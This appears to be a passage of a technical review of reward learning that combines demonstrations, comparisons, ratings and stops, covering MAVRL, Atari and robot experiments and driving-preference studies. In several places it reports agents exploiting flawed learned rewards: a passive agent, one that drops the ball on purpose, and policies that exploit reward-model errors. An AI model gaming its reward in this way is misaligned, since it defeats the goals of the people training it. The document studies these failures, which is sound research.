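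In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) averaged separately trained rewards in four tasks. They reported scores on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly what an agent achieves with the true reward. The average scored 54.9 in a gridworld with a cliff and 59.9 in Lunar Lander, while demonstrations alone scored 80.4 and 115.7. In a gridworld with a trap, the average scored 47.3, compared with 78.3 for comparisons alone.

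The trouble with combining separately learned rewards more likely comes from places where one source has no information than from differences in the rewards' scale and shaping, which Baur and colleagues blame. If the rewards were otherwise correct, adding them would still lead to the same best policy despite those differences. Suppose the demonstrations never go near the trap, and the reward model trained on them happens to score it at 0.8, while the model trained on comparisons correctly scores it at −0.6. Their average is 0.1, so the trap looks slightly attractive. A joint fit could settle near −0.6, because the demonstrations provide no reason to prefer a higher value.

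### MAVRL

Baur and colleagues' method, MAVRL, learns jointly from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops (moments when a supervisor interrupts the agent). A single neural network estimates the reward for each action in each situation, along with the uncertainty in that estimate. Each type of feedback has its own formula for how likely the feedback would be under a given reward, and training adds up the logarithms of those probabilities.

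For demonstrations, MAVRL applies the Boltzmann-rational model to one action at a time:

P(action a in situation s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b))

The sum runs over the actions b available in that situation. For an arm with five actions at each of 20 steps, this takes 100 terms, compared with 95 trillion for a sum over whole trajectories. MAVRL can therefore include the normalising sum that DemPref's published formula omits.

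This approach requires the model to learn Q-values as well as rewards, and the two have to agree. Training therefore pulls the reward for a step toward the drop in Q-value from that step to the next:

reward ≈ Q(s, a) − γ · Q(next situation, next action)

Here γ is the discount factor, for example 0.99. Without this link, the Q-values could fit the demonstrations perfectly without them affecting the reward at all. Baur and colleagues confirm that learning from demonstrations and stops requires giving the link some weight.

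MAVRL's loss function needs no hand-set weights for the different sources. However, how strongly each source affects the reward still depends on its β and the amount of feedback it provides.

### Two sources against one

The table shows MAVRL's average score over 10 runs on the scale from 0 to 100. The three gridworlds used one demonstration and 64 comparisons. CartPole, a balancing task, and Acrobot, a swinging task, used four demonstrations and 256 comparisons. Lunar Lander used 32 demonstrations and 256 comparisons. The runs that combined both sources used the full amount of each, unlike those in the LEOPARD experiments.

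| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Both | All four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 100 |
| Gridworld with rare rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Gridworld with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 77.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 75.6 | 93.5 |

Combining demonstrations and comparisons beat using the better of the two alone only in CartPole. In three other tasks, the combination scored within about one point of the better source. It mainly protected against choosing the worse source, rather than pooling the information in both. That protection is still useful when nobody knows in advance which source to trust. In the gridworld with a trap, the demonstration alone scored 46.5, and adding comparisons raised the score to 77.1.

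Lunar Lander is the exception. Adding 256 comparisons to the same 32 demonstrations lowered the score from 115.7 to 75.6. Fewer demonstrations cannot explain this drop, so it is stronger evidence than the LEOPARD result in the same game that adding comparisons can do harm.

Neither team explains why Lunar Lander goes wrong. Both used 32-step clips, many of which probably contain no landing. If so, most comparisons would be about how the craft flies, and the resulting reward could lead the agent to delay landing. In the gridworlds, Baur and colleagues found that learning from comparisons gave high rewards to places the agent often passed through on the way to the goal. Hovering above the pad would be a similar mistake, but they did not report whether the lander did this.

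All four sources together did better than any single source in the three gridworlds. Ratings and stops therefore added information that demonstrations and comparisons lacked, with ratings reliably identifying the goal and stops marking dangerous areas.

That advantage largely disappeared when Baur and colleagues gave every combination the same total amount of feedback. With 64 pieces of feedback in the gridworld with a trap, comparisons alone scored 74.5 (standard error 6.1), demonstrations and comparisons together scored 55.9 (5.1), and all four sources scored 46.3 (0.2). The lower score for all four sources is unlikely to be due to chance. In the gridworld with rare rewards, all four sources scored 52.9 and comparisons alone scored 70.0, but that difference is about one standard error.

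The right mixture can prevent some of the harm. In Lunar Lander, an automatic search over how much of each source to use brought the four-source score to 112.4, close to the 115.7 from demonstrations alone, and raised the two-source score to 94.0 (standard error 13.4). But the search chose the amounts based on the resulting agents' performance on the true reward, which is not available when people have to teach the goal. It also failed to find a good mixture for the gridworld with a trap, even though it could have used comparisons almost exclusively.

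### One bad demonstration

Baur and colleagues next made one source at a time unreliable in the gridworlds, without adjusting the model to account for it. For example, they produced the demonstration with almost random actions (a β of 0.1), while the model used a β of 10, which describes a nearly perfect demonstrator. For comparisons, the true β was 0.01 and the model used 5.

| Feedback | Damaged source | Cliff | Rare rewards | Trap |
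|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | Comparisons | 46.9 | 20.0 | 43.0 |
| Demonstrations only | Demonstrations | 15.0 | 9.9 | 43.0 |
| All four | None | 100 | 100 | 95.3 |
| All four | Comparisons | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| All four | Demonstrations | 38.1 | 50.0 | 73.0 |
| All four | All | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |

Bad comparisons, ratings or stops did little harm to the joint fit. In the gridworld with rare rewards, the score of an agent trained only on comparisons fell from 80 to 20 when the comparisons were bad, but an agent that also had the other three sources of feedback still scored 90.

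But with a bad demonstration, the cliff score fell from 100 to 38.1, about as low as when all four sources were bad. This happened even though the model had only one demonstration, a nearly random walk through the grid, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops that were all undamaged.

The assumed β helps explain why. Suppose the model is choosing between the right reward and a wrong one that reverses every preference, and the demonstrator has two possible actions at each step. At one step, the demonstrator takes the action whose Q-value is 0.3 lower than the other's under the right reward and 0.3 higher under the wrong one. With a β of 10, that step counts as 10 · 0.3 = 3 nats of evidence for the wrong reward, and ten such steps count as 30 nats.

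The simulated teacher compares clips by their average reward per step. With a β of 5 and clips that differ by 0.1 per step, a correct answer provides only 0.5 nats of evidence, so it takes 60 correct answers to offset the ten bad steps. If the teacher makes as many errors as the model predicts, the average evidence per answer falls to 0.12 nats, and it takes about 245 answers.

DemPref guarded against this by setting β for demonstrations to a fiftieth of its value for comparisons. MAVRL assumed the demonstrator was more reliable than the judge, although the two values of β are not directly comparable because one applies to Q-values and the other to average rewards. Baur and colleagues note that the model could estimate β along with the reward. That might have exposed the bad demonstration, since the other 384 pieces of feedback contradicted it, but in this experiment they kept the wrong value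 to measure the damage.

The damage was also extreme, since most people who demonstrate a task badly are clumsy or cautious, and almost nobody acts at random. A cautious driver's errors all go in the same direction instead of scattering as random actions do. They therefore look like a preference, which could make them harder to identify as errors with a joint fit.

### Robot policies that imitate first

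Recent robot systems often still start with imitation. One example is the vision-language-action model, a large neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers first train it on recordings of people operating robots, then refine it with judgments about its own attempts.

*Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) refines one such model, OpenVLA, by teaching it to prefer good actions to bad ones without a separate reward model. Its training batches are 50% expert actions, 25% actions from people who stepped in to help, and 25% actions that led to failure, a balance the researchers chose to keep training stable.

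Keeping demonstrations in half of every batch should make the robot less likely to forget its basic skills. A similar permanent store of demonstrations in the Atari study helped in Private Eye but seems to have held agents back in Enduro. A robot would face the same limit only if it could otherwise do better than the people who trained it, and for many manipulation tasks even matching them would be an achievement.

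Some systems derive the comparisons from the demonstrations. *Affordance-Conditioned Decision Making* (2026) trains a robot to follow written directions through a building with several floors. After learning to imitate an expert, the robot tries the route by itself. Straying more than 0.5 metres or 30 degrees from the expert's route for two steps in a row counts as a deviation, and an error of more than 1.5 metres or 60 degrees counts as an immediate failure. A planning program then finds a way back to the expert's route. The robot learns to prefer normal and recovery movements to deviations.

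This addresses a weakness of imitation. An expert who never gets lost can't demonstrate how to recover, and the submarine in Seaquest had a similar problem on screens the tester never saw. But these comparisons add no independent information about the goal. If the robot saves time by walking around the other side of a table, the program will still label that as a deviation. The comparisons always agree with the demonstrations, so they cannot reveal a poor one.

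Other developers train general reward models that score a robot's attempts from video across many tasks. *Robometer* (2026) does this at scale using comparisons between trajectories. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models on recordings of real robots with human-checked labels. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to score robot attempts was the most accurate overall, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. As of January 2026, the accuracy of the leading general-purpose models still varied across robots and scenes.

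*RoboReward* also reports that more accurate reward models produced better policies in simulation and on real robots, and that even small reward errors could affect learning. This is more encouraging than the experiments by Tien and colleagues, in which accurate reward models still trained bad policies. Both findings can be true, because better accuracy can help on average even though a policy may still exploit an error that the test recordings do not reveal.

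A general reward model adds a third source of information about the task, learned from other people's robots and labels. If it conflicts with the local demonstrator's behavior, the robot may need a few comparisons from its own user to determine which to follow.

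## How many of these failures were real disagreements between the sources?

None of the documented failures clearly required the demonstrator and the judge to want different things. In many of the experiments, the two couldn't have disagreed, because a single true score produced both the demonstrations and the comparisons. The best evidence of real disagreement comes from driving studies that trained no reward model. In two of them, people preferred a car that drove more cautiously than they did.

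### Six possible causes

Ibarz and colleagues separate four reasons why an agent that learns from comparisons might score badly. Demonstrations add limited skill and limited coverage:

- Poor fit: the reward model does not match its own training labels.
- Poor optimisation: the agent fails to collect the reward that the model offers.
- Labelling mistakes: the annotator picks the wrong clip by accident.
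- A different goal: the annotator wants something that the true score does not count.
- Limited skill: the demonstrator knows what they want but cannot do it.
- Limited coverage: the data leaves out situations that matter.

A simulated teacher makes no labelling mistakes and judges only by the score, which leaves two of the original four causes of failure, poor fit and poor optimisation. Ibarz and colleagues therefore attribute the difference between rewards learned from simulated and human judgments to people's labelling mistakes and to goals that differ from the score. They added artificial mistakes to the simulated teacher's answers to separate these two causes.

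Coverage is a problem for comparisons as well as demonstrations, as it was for the frozen reward models in Atari.

Only one of the six causes, a different goal, is a disagreement about what the agent should do. But Ibarz and colleagues define it as a difference between the annotator's goal and the game's score, which leaves out the demonstrator. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators penalised deaths that the score ignored. The demonstrator presumably tried not to die either, so the two human sources may have agreed.

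### How much harm did labelling mistakes do?

The mislabelling experiment used the same conditions as the contractors had, except that a simulated teacher gave the labels and got some wrong. When it made mistakes at the contractors' rate of 5% to 10% (340 to 680 wrong labels over a full run), performance dropped only slightly in most games but badly in Montezuma's Revenge.

The design of the reward model helps explain why annotators' mistakes did little harm in most games. The model assumes that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers would be right by chance, so the model already allows for a 5% error rate on clear choices. Random mistakes also preserve the order in which behaviours are ranked. If annotators reverse 10% of clear choices, a Bradley-Terry model without that allowance still fits a reward gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2 in favour of the better clip.

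Games with rare rewards are more vulnerable to labeling errors because most of their labels are ties. Suppose 5% of all labels are wrong, and a wrong label on a tie creates a false preference. The table shows the effect on 1,000 labels.

| | Frequent rewards | Rare rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a clear winner | 800 | 50 |
| Correct preferences in the data | 760 | 47.5 |
| Reversed preferences | 40 | 2.5 |
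| False preferences created from ties | 10 | 47.5 |
| Share of preferences that are wrong | 6% | 51% |

When rewards are rare, the same error rate results in about as many false preferences as true ones. Private Eye also has rare rewards, but comparisons had already lowered its agents' scores below those from imitation, so the scores may have had less room to fall.

Random mistakes therefore explain part of the contractors' poor result in Montezuma's Revenge, but probably not the results in Pong and Breakout. A different goal better explains those results, since the annotators valued hitting the ball above scoring.

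However, Ibarz and colleagues do not explain how they decided that a contractor's label was a mistake. If they counted every departure from the game score, the error rate would include labels where a contractor deliberately marked down a death, and true slips would be rarer than 5% to 10%. Contractors may also repeat the same slip, for example by often missing a fast event on the screen, and repeated errors harm the reward more than random ones.

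### One reward behind both sources

If a simulated teacher generates demonstrations and comparisons from the same true reward, the two sources cannot really disagree about the goal. The Boltzmann-rational model also rules out real disagreement when a learner applies it to both sources, because they share one set of reward weights even if each has its own β. A low β makes the teacher's choices more random but doesn't change which behaviour has the highest reward. To represent a real disagreement, the model would need separate reward weights for demonstrations and comparisons.

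This limit applies to the simulated DemPref experiments by Bıyık and colleagues, the LEOPARD experiments by Brown and colleagues, the MAVRL experiments, the feeding and scratching robots, and T-REX with rankings by game score. The failures in these cases must have other causes. For instance, when comparisons lowered MAVRL's score in Lunar Lander, the comparisons and demonstrations had the same goal.

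*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still relies on the assumption, modeling demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops as choices under a single set of weights. In this model, as β grows without limit, a demonstration implies that the person prefers it to every alternative. That would be false for a driver who wants the car to leave more room than they leave when driving themselves.

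The main Atari runs are a mixed case, because a human tester gave the demonstrations and a program judged by points. The two sources could disagree only if the tester was playing for something other than points. Nothing suggests this, and the tester's losing record in Pong looks like a lack of skill.

Telling people what to want also leaves little to disagree about. The 15 people who trained the physical Fetch arm gave both demonstrations and comparisons, but all were assigned the same task. They could still weigh parts of the task differently, but the study could not separate these differences from their trouble with the controls.

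Researchers could use simulated teachers to study disagreement by giving the demonstrator and the judge different rewards. In the MAVRL experiments, Baur and colleagues made one source unreliable by adding randomness rather than changing the goal.

### Drivers who preferred a more cautious car

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested the assumption that people want a car to copy their driving. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator, with lane changes, an expressway exit and several intersections. In a later session, they rode as passengers through four tasks based on parts of that route. They experienced each task in four driving styles: their own recorded driving, an aggressive style, a defensive style and another participant's driving.

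Participants did not know that one of the cars was driving in their own style. The researchers changed the scenery and shuffled the order of the rides. They also smoothed out the jerks caused by the simulator's controls, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving from those jerks. Participants rated each ride on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also gave each style a defensiveness score, which averaged measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

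Overall, participants preferred styles significantly more defensive than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one task. But the difference in defensiveness was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one of the others, participants on average chose a more aggressive style than their own. On that task, one participant said the car left more room than they would have, although it was replaying their own driving.

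These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. A person who picks their own style 80% of the time has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of picking another at least once in four tasks, which is almost exactly nine in 15. The significance test probably overstates the certainty because it treated about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent, although one person's ratings are likely to resemble each other. Participants could also choose from only four styles, so the study can't show how much more caution they wanted.

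The study's other finding makes it less clear that this was a real disagreement. On each task, between 80% and 93% of participants preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% misidentified their own style. Defensiveness correlated at 0.86 between the style people preferred and the style they thought was theirs, but at only 0.40 between the style they thought was theirs and their actual style. Many of these drivers may have wanted the car to drive as they do, but been mistaken about how they drive.

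The instructions also matter, because Basu and colleagues asked participants to drive as they would on real roads, not to show a car how it should drive. Someone deliberately teaching a car might leave more room. The result is therefore stronger evidence against learning from recordings of everyday driving than against learning from demonstrations given as lessons.

A later study by Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, avoids one weakness of this experiment, the lack of any sensation of motion, by using a simulator with a motion system. It tested how people want a car to steer on rural roads. Of the 42 people recruited in Germany, ten dropped out with motion sickness. The remaining 32 rode with four driving styles, including an imitation of their own, in two kinds of weather. They showed a notable preference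 for a more passive style, and the study could not confirm that people prefer a car that imitates their own driving.

Other research is mixed on whether people want a car to drive the way they do. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) cites nine works to support the view that drivers tend to prefer a style like their own, but it also notes that most drivers don't know which settings they prefer. *MAVERIC* (2023) cites earlier studies in which people preferred or trusted defensive driving, and in one of them aggressive drivers preferred it even more strongly. The paper proposes a system that uses the owner's driving as a reference point and lets the owner ask for a car that drives more or less aggressively than they do.

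### Taking the safe option

Bıyık and colleagues also cite research on risk as a reason demonstrations may not match what people want. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost them a $500 ticket, while stopping would make them late and also cost a fine. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating then had the higher expected reward. Participants understood the task, since they picked the better option in 93% of trials where the expected rewards were far apart.

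In another experiment, people and a robot arm stacked cups. A stable tower was worth 20 points and never fell. An unstable tower was worth 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Most of the 50 people in an online survey chose the stable tower, and the ten people in the laboratory chose it in 75% of trials.

Noise alone cannot explain a majority for the lower average. The Boltzmann-rational model predicts

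P(stable) = exp(20β) / [exp(20β) + exp(21β)] = 1 / [1 + exp(β)]

which is one half when β is 0 and smaller for any positive β. Kwon and colleagues therefore used a model from behavioural economics, Cumulative Prospect Theory, which transforms both rewards and probabilities. A positive reward R counts as R to the power α. With α at 0.9 and the probabilities left unchanged, the stable tower is worth 14.8 and the unstable one 13.2, so even this slight adjustment reverses the order.

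Kwon and colleagues describe the safe choice as a cognitive bias. It could instead be a preference, because someone who values certainty makes no mistake by giving up one point on average. A robot learning the person's reward from this choice would need to know which it was, because it should build the unstable tower if the choice was a bias and the stable tower if it was a preference.

Risk can also make a consistent person appear to contradict themselves. Suppose someone demonstrates the stable tower, then compares a clip of it with a clip of the unstable tower still standing. They may well prefer the second clip, because it shows 105 points and the danger has passed. A learner that ignores risk would infer from the demonstration that the person prefers the stable tower, and from the comparison that they prefer the unstable one. Kwon and colleagues did not test this, because they never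 collected both kinds of feedback for the same task.

The yellow-light participants answered questions instead of driving, so the same caution can also affect comparisons. It should affect them more when people judge a plan with an uncertain result than when they watch finished clips.

### The cases by cause

The table gives the best-supported cause for each main failure and rates the evidence for that cause. Some cases have more than one.

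| Case | Outcome | Best-supported cause | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro with demonstrations | Lower score than with comparisons alone | Limited skill, and an imitation loss that opposed the learned reward | Fairly strong: phasing out the loss raised the score |
| Breakout with automatic labels | Lower score | Limited coverage: the tester never tunnelled | Weak: noisy scores, explanation untested |
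| Private Eye with comparisons | Worse than imitation | Limited coverage: nearly all pairs were ties | Moderate: automatic labels reversed the damage |
| Montezuma's Revenge with human judges | Passive agent | A different goal from the score, and labelling mistakes | Moderate: artificial mistakes also did harm |
| Pong and Breakout with human judges | Agent sometimes dropped the ball on purpose | A different goal from the score | Moderate: one run per setting |
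| Reward pits | Repetitive, useless behaviour | A different goal: annotators rewarded signs of exploration | Weak: mechanism untested |
| Seaquest | Submarine never surfaced | Removal of the boundaries between games | Moderate: not tested separately |
| Frozen reward models in three Atari games | Learned reward rose while the score collapsed | Limited coverage | Fairly strong: the teacher made no mistakes |
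| Ranked demonstrations in Seaquest | Inactive agent rated far above a player | Limited coverage | Strong: one more ranked recording corrected the rating |
| Enduro with crowd rankings | Score near zero | Labelling mistakes | Moderate: correct rankings worked |
| Feeding, Reacher and scratching robots | Accurate reward models trained bad policies | Limited coverage | Strong: all the labels were correct |
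| Simulated Fetch arm | Three demonstrations worse than one | Limited skill, or a term missing from the formula | Weak: eight runs, never separated |
| Physical Fetch arm, demonstrations only | Often did not reach for the goal | Limited skill and limited coverage | Moderate: both were present |
| LEOPARD and MAVRL in Lunar Lander | Lower score with both sources than with demonstrations alone | Unknown | Only a different goal is ruled out |
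| MAVRL with a nearly random demonstration | Score in one gridworld fell from 100 to 38 | Limited skill, which the model mistook for near-perfection | Strong: researchers created the fault |

The Seaquest failure fits none of the six causes well. The agent pursued its reward competently, but the researchers had changed what happened after a lost game, so the agent's objective no longer matched the score they used to grade it.

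A different goal is the best-supported explanation in three of the 15 cases, all with human judges in Atari games. Even in these cases, the conflict might disappear if the judges had more time or information. A contractor who watched a whole game of Pong instead of short clips would be unlikely to want the agent to give away a point to get an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, a contractor who knew the scoring might accept several deaths to get a key, or might still dislike them. Montezuma's Revenge is therefore the most plausible case of disagreement with the score, but it is not evidence that the contractors disagreed with the tester.

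### Could skill and noise explain nearly everything?

One interpretation is that people want the same thing throughout but express it badly. The table and an experiment that collected both sources from the same people give this view some support. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards in a gridworld. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations harder with slippery controls. Participants' comparisons were close to optimal, and estimating β from their data improved what the robot learned from their demonstrations.

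But the researchers had assigned the rewards, so the participants had little reason to contradict themselves. The experiment shows how much trouble a bad interface can cause when the goal is fixed, but it did not test what happens when people bring their own goals.

Driving in a simulator also takes skill. Basu and colleagues found that participants with a year or less of driving experience could not use the simulator properly, and others complained about the steering and brakes. A driver who brakes late because the pedal feels wrong will look more aggressive than they are. Smoothing the recordings removed some of the jitter but would not have restored the distance lost by late braking. Clumsiness can therefore skew demonstrations in one direction, as a real preference would.

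Treating every departure as noise also has a drawback, however. In the same research on rationality, which simulated people with systematic biases, fitting β helped when they were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. For some biases, all the candidate rewards explained the demonstrations about equally well, so no choice of β could recover the right one.

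Using simulated teachers may instead have hidden real disagreements between the sources. People supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons in only four of the table's 15 cases, and in three of those the judges' labels differed from the score in a consistent direction. Few disagreements appeared partly because few experiments allowed one. But those three cases come from a single study with the same kind of annotators and probably similar instructions, so they don't provide a general rate either.

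Limited skill, noise and gaps in the data are enough to explain most of the recorded failures. But experiments with an assigned or simulated goal provide almost no evidence about how often demonstrations and comparisons would conflict for people pursuing their own goals.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

A direct test would collect both demonstrations and comparisons from the same people, first with an assigned goal and then with their own. Suppose a driver can follow the car in front by two or three seconds. They choose two seconds in eight of ten free drives, but three seconds in eight of ten comparisons they make as a passenger.

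A learner could explain these 20 choices in several ways:

| Explanation | Chance of a short gap when driving | Chance of a long gap when comparing | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, indifferent between the gaps | 50% | 50% | −13.9 |
| One reward for the long gap, with random driving | 50% | 80% | −11.9 |
| Separate rewards for driving and riding | 80% | 80% | −10.0 |

A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit. Separate rewards make the data 47 times as probable as indifference does, but only about seven times as probable as the explanation with random driving. A learner that can choose any β for demonstrations can therefore treat much of a real conflict as noise. Twenty choices from one person would be too few to show whether the sources really disagree, especially as the model with separate rewards is more flexible and will tend to fit better even if they don't.

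Even if separate rewards clearly did better than a shared one, that would not prove that the driver has two goals, because bad brakes could produce the same choices. If the researchers assign the driver a goal of keeping a three-second gap and the driver still ends up at two, the cause is limited skill. The researchers can also use these trials to estimate β for each source, then hold those values fixed when people pursue their own goals.

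If the driver can keep a three-second gap when told to, the next step is to show them a recording of their free driving beside a version with a longer gap. Someone who had misjudged their own style should drive differently after seeing it and being asked to teach the car. Someone who still drives at two seconds but wants three as a passenger has different preferences for the two roles. To test whether differences in coverage explain the conflict, the demonstrations and comparisons should include the same roads and traffic. To test whether risk explains it, some comparisons should show only the odds and others the outcome.

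For Atari, a researcher could test whether the contractors' supposed goal is enough to produce a passive agent by using a simulated teacher that penalises every death in Montezuma's Revenge but makes no random mistakes. A second simulated teacher could follow the game score but make mistakes at the contractors' rate, as in the original mislabelling experiment, and a third could both penalise deaths and make mistakes at that rate. The demonstrations could come from either the tester or an agent trained on the same penalised score. If the agent became passive only with the tester's demonstrations, a conflict between the sources would be a likely cause. If it became passive with both sets of demonstrations, the penalty alone would be enough. Each combination would need many more runs than the one run per setting that the contractors' labels allowed.
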